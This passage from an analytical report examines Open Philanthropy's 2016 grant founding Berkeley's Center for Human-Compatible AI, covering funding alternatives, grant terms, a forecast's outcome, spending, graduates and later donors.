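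These sums add up to $2.12 million, nearly twice what the Open Philanthropy grant paid in an average year, but they provided much less than that grant per year. The Leverhulme money came to $150,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute's projects lasted three years at most. If Russell spread the institute's money and DARPA's over three years, the three sources together would have provided about $357,000 a year. With the new grant, the total would have been about $1.47 million a year, just short of the lower estimate for the center's first year.

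Open Philanthropy understood that most of Russell's existing funding was "already or will soon be accounted for". It could support a research group, but not also staff, postdocs and meetings for people at other universities.

### Would Russell have started a center anyway?

Open Philanthropy said that, without the grant, Russell did not intend to announce a center unless he first had a large amount of new money from elsewhere. It also knew of no other funder that would consider giving the center a large sum in the near future.

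The claim presumably came from Russell, who had an obvious interest in making it, and Open Philanthropy called it "our understanding". It is still easy to believe because Russell had little uncommitted money. But it covers only the center, including its extra students and postdocs, its staff and its public name, and not Russell's own research.

The claim also doesn't rule out a later launch. Russell might have found another donor after a year or two, in which case the grant only let the center open sooner. Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, so an earlier start was worth something to it, but less than a center that would otherwise never have opened. The most likely source of money for a later launch was the US government.

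### The National Science Foundation application

Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of academic computer science, for an Expeditions in Computing award, which was among the largest grants that NSF's computing directorate made. Open Philanthropy said it chose not to wait for the result because it expected no decision until at least a few months after the final deadline in January 2017, and because it understood that the awards were very competitive.

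The rules of the competition support both reasons. The National Science Foundation's call for proposals, *Expeditions in Computing*, required applicants to submit a ten-page preliminary description by 2 May 2016. Only applicants the NSF then invited could submit a full proposal, due on 18 January 2017. The NSF planned to make two to four awards nationwide. When Open Philanthropy made its decision in August, Russell had probably completed only the first stage.

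Open Philanthropy seems to have misunderstood how long the NSF award would last. It described the award as $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but the NSF was offering up to $2 million a year for five years. The maximum total is the same, but the money would have come twice as fast.

This strengthens the case for not waiting, because the center could have used both grants, even though an Expeditions award would have made Open Philanthropy's money less critical. An Expeditions award at the maximum rate and the Open Philanthropy grant would together have provided $3.1 million a year, less than half of Russell's full budget.

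The wait would also have been long. The NSF did not announce the winners until early 2018, more than a year after the final deadline. As Wright (2018), in *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing*, reported on 1 March, it gave $10 million each to three projects:

- software for fast, secure decisions on live data, led by Ion Stoica at Berkeley
- practical quantum computers, led by Frederic Chong at the University of Chicago
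- imaging deep inside the body with scattered light, led by Ashutosh Sabharwal at Rice University

Russell's application almost certainly failed, although neither he nor the NSF appears to have announced the result. The three awards used up the $30 million the NSF had planned to spend on the competition. The competition's rules allowed each researcher to take part in only one proposal, so if Russell led his own, he could not also have been an investigator on Stoica's. Russell later described an NSF workshop in October 2022 as the center's first government-funded one.

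The private grant might have affected the NSF application, though there is no evidence that it did. Full proposals had to list the applicants' other current and pending funding, so reviewers would have seen $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. They might have taken it as a sign of commitment or as a reason to fund someone else. Russell could not have offered the money as a matching contribution, because the NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing.

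Waiting until March 2018 to make the grant would have delayed the center by at least a year and a half. American doctoral programmes usually take applications around December for the following autumn, so a center that opened in August 2016 could advertise for students to start in autumn 2017, while one that opened in spring 2018 would mostly have had to wait until autumn 2019.

### Why five years?

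Open Philanthropy did not explain how long-term support would help Russell recruit, but the reason is fairly clear. A computer science doctorate at an American university takes about five years, and professors are expected to find funding for their students for most of that time. A professor with funding for one year has to turn good applicants away or make promises that may be hard to keep.

Assured funding matters most for an unfamiliar subject. In 2016, a student who chose AI safety could not count on finding another supervisor or grant in the field if the money ran out. Doctoral students had some protection because they could earn money by teaching or move to a different project. Postdocs and administrators usually had no such fallback, so a center with only a year of funding would have been less attractive to them.

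A later grant gives a rough idea of how many students the money could support. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes an October 2017 recommendation of $1,450,016 over four years for work led by Dragan and Sergey Levine, who also taught at Berkeley. The two professors would each spend about a fifth of their time on the project, and four graduate students would help them. The grant came to about $91,000 a year per student, including the project's other costs. At the same rate, $1.11 million a year would support about twelve students, or fewer once the center had paid for postdocs, staff and meetings.

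Even five years was slightly too short to support a new student through a whole degree. A student who applied after the launch and started in autumn 2017 would normally finish in 2022, about a year after the grant ended, so Russell would need a renewal or some savings to cover the final year. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2021, about seven months before the original five years ended.

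In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted six students who completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. The timing fits a five-year grant, but some of the students, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, were already at Berkeley when the center opened. The count therefore doesn't show that students came because the money was secure.

A funder that makes a long commitment can't easily change its mind. With annual grants, which is how Open Philanthropy began funding MIRI, a funder can look at a year's work before paying for the next. Open Philanthropy forecast how the Berkeley center would be doing after two years, when three years and $3.3 million of the commitment would remain, but it announced no plan to stop funding the center if it did badly.

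Open Philanthropy took more risk with Berkeley to make the center a safer place to join. That was reasonable for a center that mainly trained people. A funder that wanted to know quickly whether a line of research was any good would have had more reason to pay for one year at a time.

### Gift or sponsored research?

How much control Open Philanthropy could keep over the money depended on whether Berkeley classified it as a gift or a sponsored award, the two ways American universities accept private money for research. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) defines a gift as a voluntary contribution where the funder gets no substantial benefit and keeps no control over the money. Under a sponsored award, the university agrees to provide something in return, such as a defined piece of work.

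A funder can still restrict a gift to a particular purpose and ask for general reports on progress and spending, but it can't direct the work from year to year. *Gifts versus Grants*, a guide from the University of California's Agriculture and Natural Resources division, explains that a donor names the general programme or research and does not hold the university to a strict budget.

A sponsor can ask for much more. UC San Diego lists terms under which later payments depend on reports or progress, and the funder can end the agreement or demand its money back if the university fails to meet its obligations. The main differences are:

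| | Gift | Sponsored award |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A general area or programme | Often a precise set of tasks |
| Reports | A summary of progress and spending | Often detailed results or itemised spending |
| Unspent money | The university normally keeps it | The funder may require its return |
| Rights to inventions and results | The university keeps them | The funder may receive some |

The word "grant" doesn't show whether the university treated this payment as a gift. According to the University of California, private foundations "almost always" use the word for their charitable payments, including those the university records as gifts. The university wrote its present policy after the Berkeley grant. The rules in force in 2016 dated from 1980 and also used specific factors, but they didn't identify which were decisive.

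The Berkeley grant was probably a gift rather than sponsored research. Open Philanthropy published a broad purpose for it and no required results. Russell wrote that the center's primary support came as gifts from organisations and individuals. Open Philanthropy also called its 2017 support for Dragan and Levine "gifts", although that project had a narrower initial plan. The fixed five-year term is some evidence against this reading, since a set period is more typical of sponsored research. The grant agreement would settle the question, but neither Berkeley nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published it.

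A 10% university charge would explain the grant's odd total. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006), as revised in 2021, sets a similar fee of 10.5% on each research gift. Most of the fee goes to the unit that administers the gift. The campus may have charged a different rate in 2016.

Open Philanthropy also limits what universities can charge for overheads, the general costs of running an institution. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets the maximum at 10% of direct costs. A $100 grant therefore can't include $10 of overhead, because that would be about 11% of the $90 left for research. The policy is undated, so it may not have applied in 2016.

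The difference between Open Philanthropy's limit and Berkeley's own gift fee would not have mattered much to the center. Berkeley could have kept up to $505,050 of the grant under the limit, or about $583,000 under the fee, leaving the center about $5 million to spend either way.

### How binding was the promise?

It is also unclear which legal entity paid the university. Good Ventures lists the grant in its database, but this doesn't show the money came directly from its account. Civic Intelligence's *Good Ventures*, which reproduces data from the foundation's 2016 tax return, lists no payment to Berkeley. The largest payment was $57 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity, to support grants from an "Open Philanthropy Project Fund" there. The Berkeley money may have come from that fund, or from the Good Ventures Foundation, a related body that files its own tax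 returns.

The route affects whether anyone had a legal duty to pay for all five years. According to the University of California, donors who give through a donor-advised fund or a family foundation often make only a non-binding pledge, because a binding one could break the rules for such bodies. The university can still treat the money as a gift, and each payment becomes irrevocable once it arrives. At the end of 2016, the Good Ventures entity in the tax return owed $1.4 million in grants it had promised but not yet paid. Four more annual payments to Berkeley would have come to $4.4 million, so this entity had apparently not bound itself to make them. Another body might have done so, or Berkeley might already have received the full grant.

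If the pledge was not binding, Russell's recruits were relying on Open Philanthropy's reputation for keeping its word. That was probably enough assurance, since a funder that abandoned its first large academic center after two years would have had trouble persuading other professors to start one.

Open Philanthropy did not publish a payment schedule, so it is unknown whether Berkeley received the money at once or in instalments. If it all came at once, Russell could have spent faster in the early years and relied on finding more later. With annual payments, the center would have had to grow more slowly or raise the difference straight away, and Open Philanthropy would have kept some informal influence even though the money was a gift.

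Open Philanthropy also didn't publish any milestones, reporting requirements or provision for what would happen if Russell left Berkeley. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, the current version of the overhead rule, bars universities from charging overheads on money they pass to other institutions. The earlier version did not include that restriction, so Berkeley might have charged overheads on any money it passed to Cornell and Michigan. If the grant was a gift, Open Philanthropy could influence the center after paying mainly through the prospect of another grant. Russell would need one to keep the center's students, let alone grow the center to $7 million a year.

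## What did the center become, and did the funder's forecast come true?

Open Philanthropy made one numerical forecast when it recommended the grant. It gave a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think CHAI had "a reasonably good reputation in the field". The forecast probably did not come true, because CHAI appears to have spent only about $1.45 million in 2018. CHAI still grew into an established research group, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support.

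### What the forecast meant

Open Philanthropy was still experimenting with such forecasts in 2016. It wanted to write down the predictions its decisions already relied on so it could check them later.

The Berkeley forecast would come true only if both conditions held, and that depended mostly on whether the center spent enough. The condition about reputation was easy to meet, because it required only one favourable adviser and Russell and his colleagues were already well regarded. If the staff gave that condition a 90% chance, their overall figure of 50% implies a chance of about 56% that the center would spend enough.

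Spending $2 million a year also depended on other donors, unless the center was willing to use up the grant early.

Several terms in the forecast were vague. "Spending" could mean a year's total or the rate at a given moment, and might or might not include the branches at Michigan and Cornell. Open Philanthropy didn't name the advisers. "The field" could mean AI safety, where people would almost certainly respect a center led by Russell, or machine learning as a whole, which mattered more for the grant's purpose. Neither condition measured how good the research was or how many people took up AI safety.

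Even a clear result would have revealed nothing about how well Open Philanthropy forecasts. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which for one forecast is

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, but a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Nor can one forecast show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time. That takes dozens of forecasts.

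The staff recommended $5.5 million for a center that they thought was as likely as not to miss its target. The target was fairly modest, since Russell thought a fully funded center might reach the target's spending level in its first year.

### Did the center spend enough?

Open Philanthropy did not add the forecast's outcome to its write-up. The best evidence comes from figures CHAI shared with outsiders who were comparing AI safety charities for donors.

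| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | $1.45 million |
| 2019 | About $3 million | $2 million |
| 2020 | $2.15 million | $1.65 million |
| 2021 | $2.2 million | $1.25 million |
| 2022 | $1.75 million | – |

These figures put the center about $550,000 short of $2 million in 2018. It could have been spending at a rate of $2 million a year by August, when the forecast came due, if it had spent at only about half that rate from January to July. But the new students who arrive in August would hardly have doubled the budget.

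The years in the table might instead be the university's financial years, which run from July to June. August 2018 would then fall in the year marked 2019, when the center spent $2 million, just enough to meet the target. This reading seems less likely, because the center gave its plans for each year shortly before the calendar year began.

The table may also omit any money spent on the center by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that employs some people who work at CHAI. Open Philanthropy began supporting BERI in July 2017. Including BERI's spending would bring the 2018 total closer to $2 million, but the forecast still looks more likely than not to have failed.

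The center was also slow to hire. An assistant director arrived in October 2017, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a chronology first written by Issa Rice. The center's first research scientist, Andrew Critch, accepted the post in March 2018, nineteen months after the launch. He had been on leave from MIRI to help start the center and BERI.

In 2019, 2020 and 2021, the center spent less than it had planned. The pandemic explains much of the gap in 2020 and 2021, but spending was already a third below plan in 2019. The center also told donors in 2017 that it wasn't looking for more money. Open Philanthropy had treated money as the main obstacle to a launch, but once the center existed, it seems to have had more trouble finding people and putting them to work than getting money.

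CHAI almost certainly met the reputation condition. *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says the center's investigators have "a very strong reputation in the field". It also cites Daniel Dewey's 2017 view that there was some evidence CHAI was helping technical AI safety grow. Dewey was on Open Philanthropy's staff and may not have counted as an adviser, but at least one adviser very likely agreed with him.

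### How accurate were Open Philanthropy's other forecasts?

By March 2022 the experiment had produced 2,850 forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) analysed the 743 that staff had marked as true or false. It reports only totals, so it gives no result for Berkeley.

| Confidence | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 of 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 of 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 of 73 | 27% |
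| 30–40% | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 of 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 of 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 of 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 of 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 of 8 | 63% |

The Berkeley forecast was exactly 50%, which puts it in the 40–50% row, where slightly under half of the forecasts came true. The staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, except when they were more than 90% sure, and they made only eight such forecasts.

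They were much less good at telling in advance which events would happen. The average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Prieto separates the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is about 0.25 here because about half of the events happened. Resolution measures how far a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and at best it would also be about 0.25. Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. The staff were well calibrated but had little specific insight into what their grantees would do. A likely reason, which Prieto mentions, is that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

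These results may overstate the staff's accuracy. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could have chosen easy questions or read an ambiguous outcome generously. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, often because staff waited until a grant came up for renewal, and there is no reason to think these resembled the forecasts that were scored. Staff had also left 115 forecasts unassessed, some because the wording was too vague to settle, and the Berkeley forecast could easily have been one of these.

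By 2022 a typical Open Philanthropy grant write-up contained three to eight forecasts, and the funder made about one forecast for every $1 million it gave. It published only one for the $5.5 million Berkeley grant. A few more, such as forecasts of how many students would join and what work they would do after graduating, would have made it much easier to tell whether the grant was working.

### How the center grew

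Russell's April 2022 report repeats the 2020 headcount, including 18 affiliated faculty and about 25 doctoral students, but also lists newcomers whom those totals leave out.

| Period | Papers | People who joined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to December 2021 | 54 | 1 postdoc, 8 affiliates, 8 graduate students |
| May 2022 to April 2023 | 32, by students | 3 postdocs, 4 affiliates, 2 graduate students |

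Counting the affiliates makes the center look bigger than it was. Most were professors with jobs elsewhere, in subjects including philosophy and engineering, and one was the writer Brian Christian. They could join without giving up their other work, so their number shows how many people were willing to associate with the center rather than how many worked there.

The paper counts need similar care because the list for 2020 and 2021 includes work on reinforcement learning with no obvious link to safety, and a widely used test of how much language models know. But it also includes a proof by Alexander Turner and others that in many settings the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power, which bears directly on the danger that worried Open Philanthropy.

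Some of the research followed the topics that Open Philanthropy had listed in 2016. Russell's 2020 report describes inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward its programmers wrote down as evidence of what they want, and relies on it mainly in situations like those they had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the robot is unsure what the reward should be and acts cautiously. This partly addresses the problem of giving a robot slightly wrong goals.

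Critch and Russell studied trade-offs among people by considering a machine that serves two owners with different beliefs about the world. Each owner will accept a deal that favours them if their own predictions prove right. The best deal that both would accept therefore gives more and more weight to the owner who predicted better as evidence comes in. Such a deal might help rivals agree to share a powerful system, but the owner who was wrong could end up with very little influence over it.

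The center also moved into subjects not on the list. In 2022 and 2023 its researchers beat Go programs that play better than any human, using a simple strategy that Russell called silly and that no person would fall for. Their wins showed that a system can be far better than people at a task on average and still fail badly against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. Other staff worked on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and advised on regulation in Europe and the United States.

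CHAI gave newcomers several ways into the field, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. It took about seven interns a year, some of whom had technical jobs and wanted to move into safety research. Its annual workshop began in May 2017 and had 85 participants in 2019. The 2021 workshop was held online, with more than 150 people from over 100 institutions. Rohin Shah, one of the center's doctoral students, started a weekly newsletter that summarised new alignment research. It began as emails to his colleagues there.

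### Where the graduates went

Russell's reports for 2022 and 2023 list these moves:

| Researcher | Next position |
|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Karthika Mohan | Assistant professor, Oregon State |
| Rohin Shah | Research scientist, DeepMind |
| Michael Dennis | DeepMind |
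| Adam Gleave | FAR.ai, a research company focused on AI safety |
| Vael Gates | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Tom Gilbert | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Postdoc, Berkeley AI Research Lab |
| Thanard Kurutach | Research scientist, Cruise, a self-driving car company |

(The 2022 report counts Mohan among six students who had finished doctorates, but elsewhere it says that she had finished a postdoc, so the correct number for that period is five.)

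The professors may matter most to a funder that wanted to build a field, because each can train students. Fernández Fisac was still working on assistance games in 2026, when he and Lazarski published their paper on robots that misread people. Shah joined DeepMind's technical safety team, where he could work on the most capable systems, which few academics can do.

The list is an incomplete record of what students did, and an employer's name doesn't always show whether someone works on safety, since DeepMind and Berkeley both hire many people who don't. Still, at least some of the center's students made careers in the field at places that would have hired only very good researchers.

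### The later grants

Open Philanthropy gave CHAI more money both directly and through BERI.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch |
| July 2017 and January 2019 | BERI | – | Earlier support |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| After January 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Continued work with CHAI |
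| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | More research and student training |

The $705,000 grant paid for one year of work by machine-learning researchers whom BERI hired, and for two years of support for the center. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it used an outside nonprofit, but one likely reason is that a small organisation can hire and buy things faster than a large public university.

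The 2021 renewal was worth about $2.4 million a year. That was 2.15 times the annual value of the first grant and more than CHAI had spent in any year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the longer commitment and extra money would let CHAI expand. It published no assessment of the first five years and no new forecast.

The renewal is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was satisfied. Its staff knew more about the center than outsiders did, and they could have ended the funding or kept it at the old level. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the renewal, had led the sceptical review of MIRI in 2016, so he was willing to be critical. But a funder can be satisfied with a center that has done little to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy also had reasons to renew that didn't depend on results, since stopping would have left students without support and damaged the field's most prominent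 academic group.

Founders Pledge's recommendation adds little independent evidence. Founders Pledge relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff, deferred to Dewey on technical safety, and repeated almost word for word the 2016 judgment that Russell was more focused on the risks than comparable academics. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants.

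### The center in 2026

The five-year renewal ended around January 2026, but CHAI may not have needed new money by then. At the end of 2021 it had about $11 million in cash and pledges. That would last until early 2028 at its planned 2022 spending of $1.75 million a year, or until about mid-2026 at $2.4 million a year.

The center is still running, and Russell is its director. According to Longterm Wiki's March 2026 summary of the center's staff page, Mark Nitzberg is executive director and Sarah Otis is assistant director. Critch is still among the researchers. CHAI's list of its people now includes faculty who had no part in the launch, such as Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who planned to take new doctoral students in autumn 2025.

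CHAI's highest known annual spending, in figures up to 2022, was $2 million, less than a third of the $7 million a year that its founder, Russell, had hoped for in 2016. It was still large for an academic group working on AI safety.

### How much of this did the grant cause?

Without the center, Russell could still have written *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on AI risk, and given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. The center gave him staff and a title journalists could quote, which may have brought him more invitations.

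The professors' papers are also weak evidence of the grant's effect. The investigators and affiliates had their own salaries and research programmes, and CHAI could list their work even if it hadn't paid for it. Hadfield-Menell, whose work on assistance games began before the center opened, would very likely have become a professor anyway.

Later students are a stronger case, but CHAI did not pay for all of them in full. Founders Pledge reported that the center was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21. Divided among 25 students, the center's entire 2020 spending would have come to $66,000 each, well below the roughly $91,000 a year per student in Open Philanthropy's grant to Dragan and Levine. The center also had to pay postdocs and staff. Other grants, teaching jobs and fellowships must have covered part of the cost. For example, one of Russell's students, Alyssa Li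 Dayan, won a Hertz Foundation fellowship.

Most of these students would have earned doctorates without CHAI, since Berkeley admits people whom other leading departments also want, but the grant could change what they studied. A student who might have worked on robot control could instead study how a robot learns what people want, and then take that interest to a first job. Measuring this effect would require comparing CHAI's students with similar students who joined other Berkeley groups in the same years. The list of graduates isn't enough, because it includes only people who chose the center.

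The grant's clearest effects were on the workshops, internships, research posts and organising staff, which would not have existed without a center. If CHAI spent the first grant evenly, the grant covered about three-quarters of the center's costs in 2018 and just over half in 2019. BERI or another nonprofit might have run workshops and hired researchers instead, but it would have had a harder time offering a Berkeley doctorate.

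## Did other donors follow?

Other donors gave to CHAI, but mostly years later and in much smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the money on one public list of the center's funding up to June 2022. The next-largest donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose first recorded gift to the center came more than four years after the launch.

A large early grant can attract other donors by showing that the funder trusts the recipient, which helps those who can't judge the research themselves. A published write-up also saves donors work, since they can start from facts already gathered. But donors may conclude from the grant that the recipient already has enough money.

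The donors' own explanations are the best way to tell these effects apart. A donor who trusted the endorsement would probably cite it, while one who only wanted the facts would use them to reach their own conclusion. If donors stayed away because the center looked well funded, gifts should have been rare at first and more common as the grant ran out. Growth in giving alone would prove little, because interest in AI risk was rising anyway.

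Ideally, we would compare CHAI with a similar center that Open Philanthropy didn't fund, but there was no close equivalent. In spring 2021, Adam Gleave wrote in *May 2021* (2021), a Long-Term Future Fund report on its grants, that there was still no other academic lab with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety.

### The first year

The trade publication Inside Philanthropy covered the grant favourably in September 2016, in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The article presented AI risk as a good opening for private donors because the research was risky and new and had little other funding, because philanthropy could be more flexible than government, and because companies had a profit motive to rush ahead.

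The article also predicted that high-profile funding would serve as an endorsement and weaken the "Terminator Factor", the habit of meeting any mention of AI risk with a joke about the film. But it called Open Philanthropy "kind of a confusing entity", which is a handicap for a funder whose endorsement might guide others.

In 2017 Dewey reported that Open Philanthropy had not "seen a lot of other funders jumping into this space". He had thought the area might become much more crowded because advanced AI was getting more attention. He was talking about the whole field, but he ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk and would probably have known about any large new donor to CHAI.

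Open Philanthropy's grantmaking may have discouraged other donors. In its 2017 suggestions for individual donors, it explained that it often filled a group's whole funding gap with a single grant, which left little for others to fund. Dewey still suggested that individuals give to CHAI, preferably through BERI, though the center wasn't seeking more money that year.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

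*As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* describes the January 2017 launch of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which was for a different kind of AI work. The fund opened with $27 million, almost five times the Berkeley grant. The Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

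The fund wanted to bring social scientists, lawyers, philosophers, faith leaders and policymakers into decisions about AI, so that engineers and technology companies would not make them alone. Its main recipients were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which shared $5.9 million in the first round of grants. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Don't let the robots rule* (2017), the fund started with self-driving cars, criminal justice and the media.

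There is no sign that the Berkeley grant prompted any of this. None of the five donors appears among CHAI's known funders, and the fund's first subjects were AI systems that people were already using or about to use. The donors would also have had only four months after CHAI's launch to agree on a joint fund. The January article lists CHAI as a separate initiative, along with a $12 million centre at Cambridge and a $10 million endowment at Carnegie Mellon. Dewey could therefore be right that few funders had entered his area, even though money for AI ethics was growing quickly.

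### Who gave to CHAI

The list behind the 95% figure is in the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists. It credits Open Philanthropy with over $17.1 million by June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to Tallinn and a few other donors, accounts for nearly $780,000. Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations from many people, accounts for just over $120,000. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore:

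17.1 ÷ (17.1 + 0.78 + 0.12) = 95%

The list leaves out a good deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended gifts for Andrew Critch's work at CHAI and for BERI's collaboration with the center. CHAI (2020) and CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) announced other gifts, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) describes the first of two grants from Effective Altruism Funds. Together these records show:

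| Date | Donor | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | A research engineer | $75,000 |
| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | General support of CHAI | $779,000 |
| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI's work with CHAI | $247,000 |
| Early 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | Critch's work at CHAI | $898,000 |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | Research engineers | $48,000 |
| Spring 2021 | Founders Pledge | Not stated | $2,330 |
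| Spring 2021 | Online donors | Not stated | $17,746 |
| Late 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI's work with CHAI | $248,000 |
| Late 2021 | Jed McCaleb | BERI's work with CHAI | $250,000 |
| Late 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI's work with CHAI | $168,000 |
| Early 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI's work with CHAI | $631,000 |

(CHAI's own notice gives the largest gift of 2020 as $799,000. BERI also received over $46,000 on Giving Tuesday that year, but it is unclear how much of that was for CHAI.)

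Adding the omitted gifts up to June 2022 and the $705,000 that Open Philanthropy gave through BERI in 2019 lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 87%. That figure includes all of the 2021 renewal, most of which was meant for later years. Counting only the part that covered the period to June 2022 lowers the share to about 79%.

These rough figures leave out Russell's earlier funding, several of Open Philanthropy's other grants to BERI, and any private gifts. But by any of these counts, CHAI depended heavily on one funder. Its only other large donor was Tallinn, who gave nearly $3 million of the roughly $3.4 million in the table.

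The timing fits the idea that the first grant made other money seem unnecessary. The gifts in the table begin in September 2020, when the grant had less than a year left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had not named CHAI in its first three rounds of recommendations, in 2019 and early 2020. After Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021, Tallinn's money went to Critch or to BERI instead of to the center's general budget, as one would expect if he thought that budget was covered. But the fund's recommendations began only in 2019, so they can't show what Tallinn would have given in 2017. Donors may also have preferred BERI for its flexibility.

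### Why they gave

The clearest example of vouching is the charity adviser Founders Pledge's recommendation of CHAI, which the center announced in June 2019 (CHAI 2019). The first reason Founders Pledge listed was that Open Philanthropy, "our research partner", considered CHAI one of the highest-impact organisations working on AI alignment. It also praised the center's research, its training of new researchers and its influence on public debate, and thought CHAI's ability to give a controversial subject academic legitimacy was especially valuable.

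Other advisers then relied on Founders Pledge. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* explains that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, used to recommend the center because of the Founders Pledge evaluation. Giving What We Can also cited Open Philanthropy's funding as a sign of cost-effectiveness. A donor who saw recommendations from all three organisations might have thought that each had examined CHAI, though much of the evidence came from Open Philanthropy.

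Giving What We Can later dropped the recommendation because it had changed which evaluators it relied on, not because it had found a fault with CHAI. Townsend (2021), one of its researchers, had already written in *Research notes for “Beneficial artificial intelligence”* that it was unclear how far a shortage of money was holding CHAI back.

These endorsements seem to have brought in little money. The $2,330 from Founders Pledge and the $17,746 from online donors would together have paid for only a few days of the center's work. But some Founders Pledge members may have given directly, and the table would not include those gifts.

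The Long-Term Future Fund made a grant to CHAI in 2020. Oliver Habryka, who wrote it up, credited CHAI with hosting some very good researchers, above all Rohin Shah, whose newsletter and summaries he valued more than most of the center's papers. But Shah was about to leave, and Habryka was sceptical of safety research that stayed too close to mainstream machine learning. He had met researchers who had to cut their most important points about alignment to get their papers through peer review. He thought there was about a 20% chance that he would change his mind about the value of such grants, though he noted that most of his colleagues did not share his scepticism.

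Habryka drew on CHAI's papers, its students' reports and his own conversations, and did not cite Open Philanthropy's judgment as a reason to give. This grant therefore seems to have come from people who already knew the center and would probably have known it no matter who had funded it.

Open Philanthropy's support can also discourage other donors. In *where i am donating in 2024*, a post on the EA Forum, one donor gave a rule of thumb of not funding anything Open Philanthropy has funded. The donor was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy. A commenter said there might be good reasons to disagree with a funder, but that treating its approval as strong evidence against a group went too far. The donor's complaint was about policy, so it applies less to a center that mostly does technical research.

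### Were these donors independent?

Tallinn's gifts are poor evidence that the 2016 grant drew new donors to AI safety. He was independently wealthy and did not need Open Philanthropy to persuade him that AI was dangerous. He had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk before CHAI existed. Fortune (2020) described him as a prominent donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and noted that he had also funded MIRI.

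Tallinn was much less independent of CHAI itself. Critch, who worked at CHAI, established the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support and helped design its process for recommending grants, according to the fund. The gifts in the table came through that fund, and some of them paid for Critch's own work or went to BERI, a nonprofit he had co-founded. That doesn't mean Critch chose them, but they are not an outsider's judgment of the center.

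The Long-Term Future Fund had ties to both Open Philanthropy and CHAI. Nick Beckstead, who later investigated CHAI's renewal for Open Philanthropy, ran the fund in 2017. By 2021 its chair, Asya Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy. Gleave, another fund manager, was a doctoral student at CHAI and took no part in the decision on the 2020 grant. All these donors belonged to the small network that had worried about AI risk before 2016 or had grown up around it since. Public records show no large philanthropic donor to CHAI from outside that network.

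### The risk of relying on one funder

A center with one main funder can collapse if that funder loses money or interest, and it may drift towards questions the funder likes. Dewey described Open Philanthropy's approach to academic grants as "really personal, hands-on", because the problems it cared about were unusual and hard to explain. Such close contact can improve research, but it also gives researchers a strong sense of what their funder wants.

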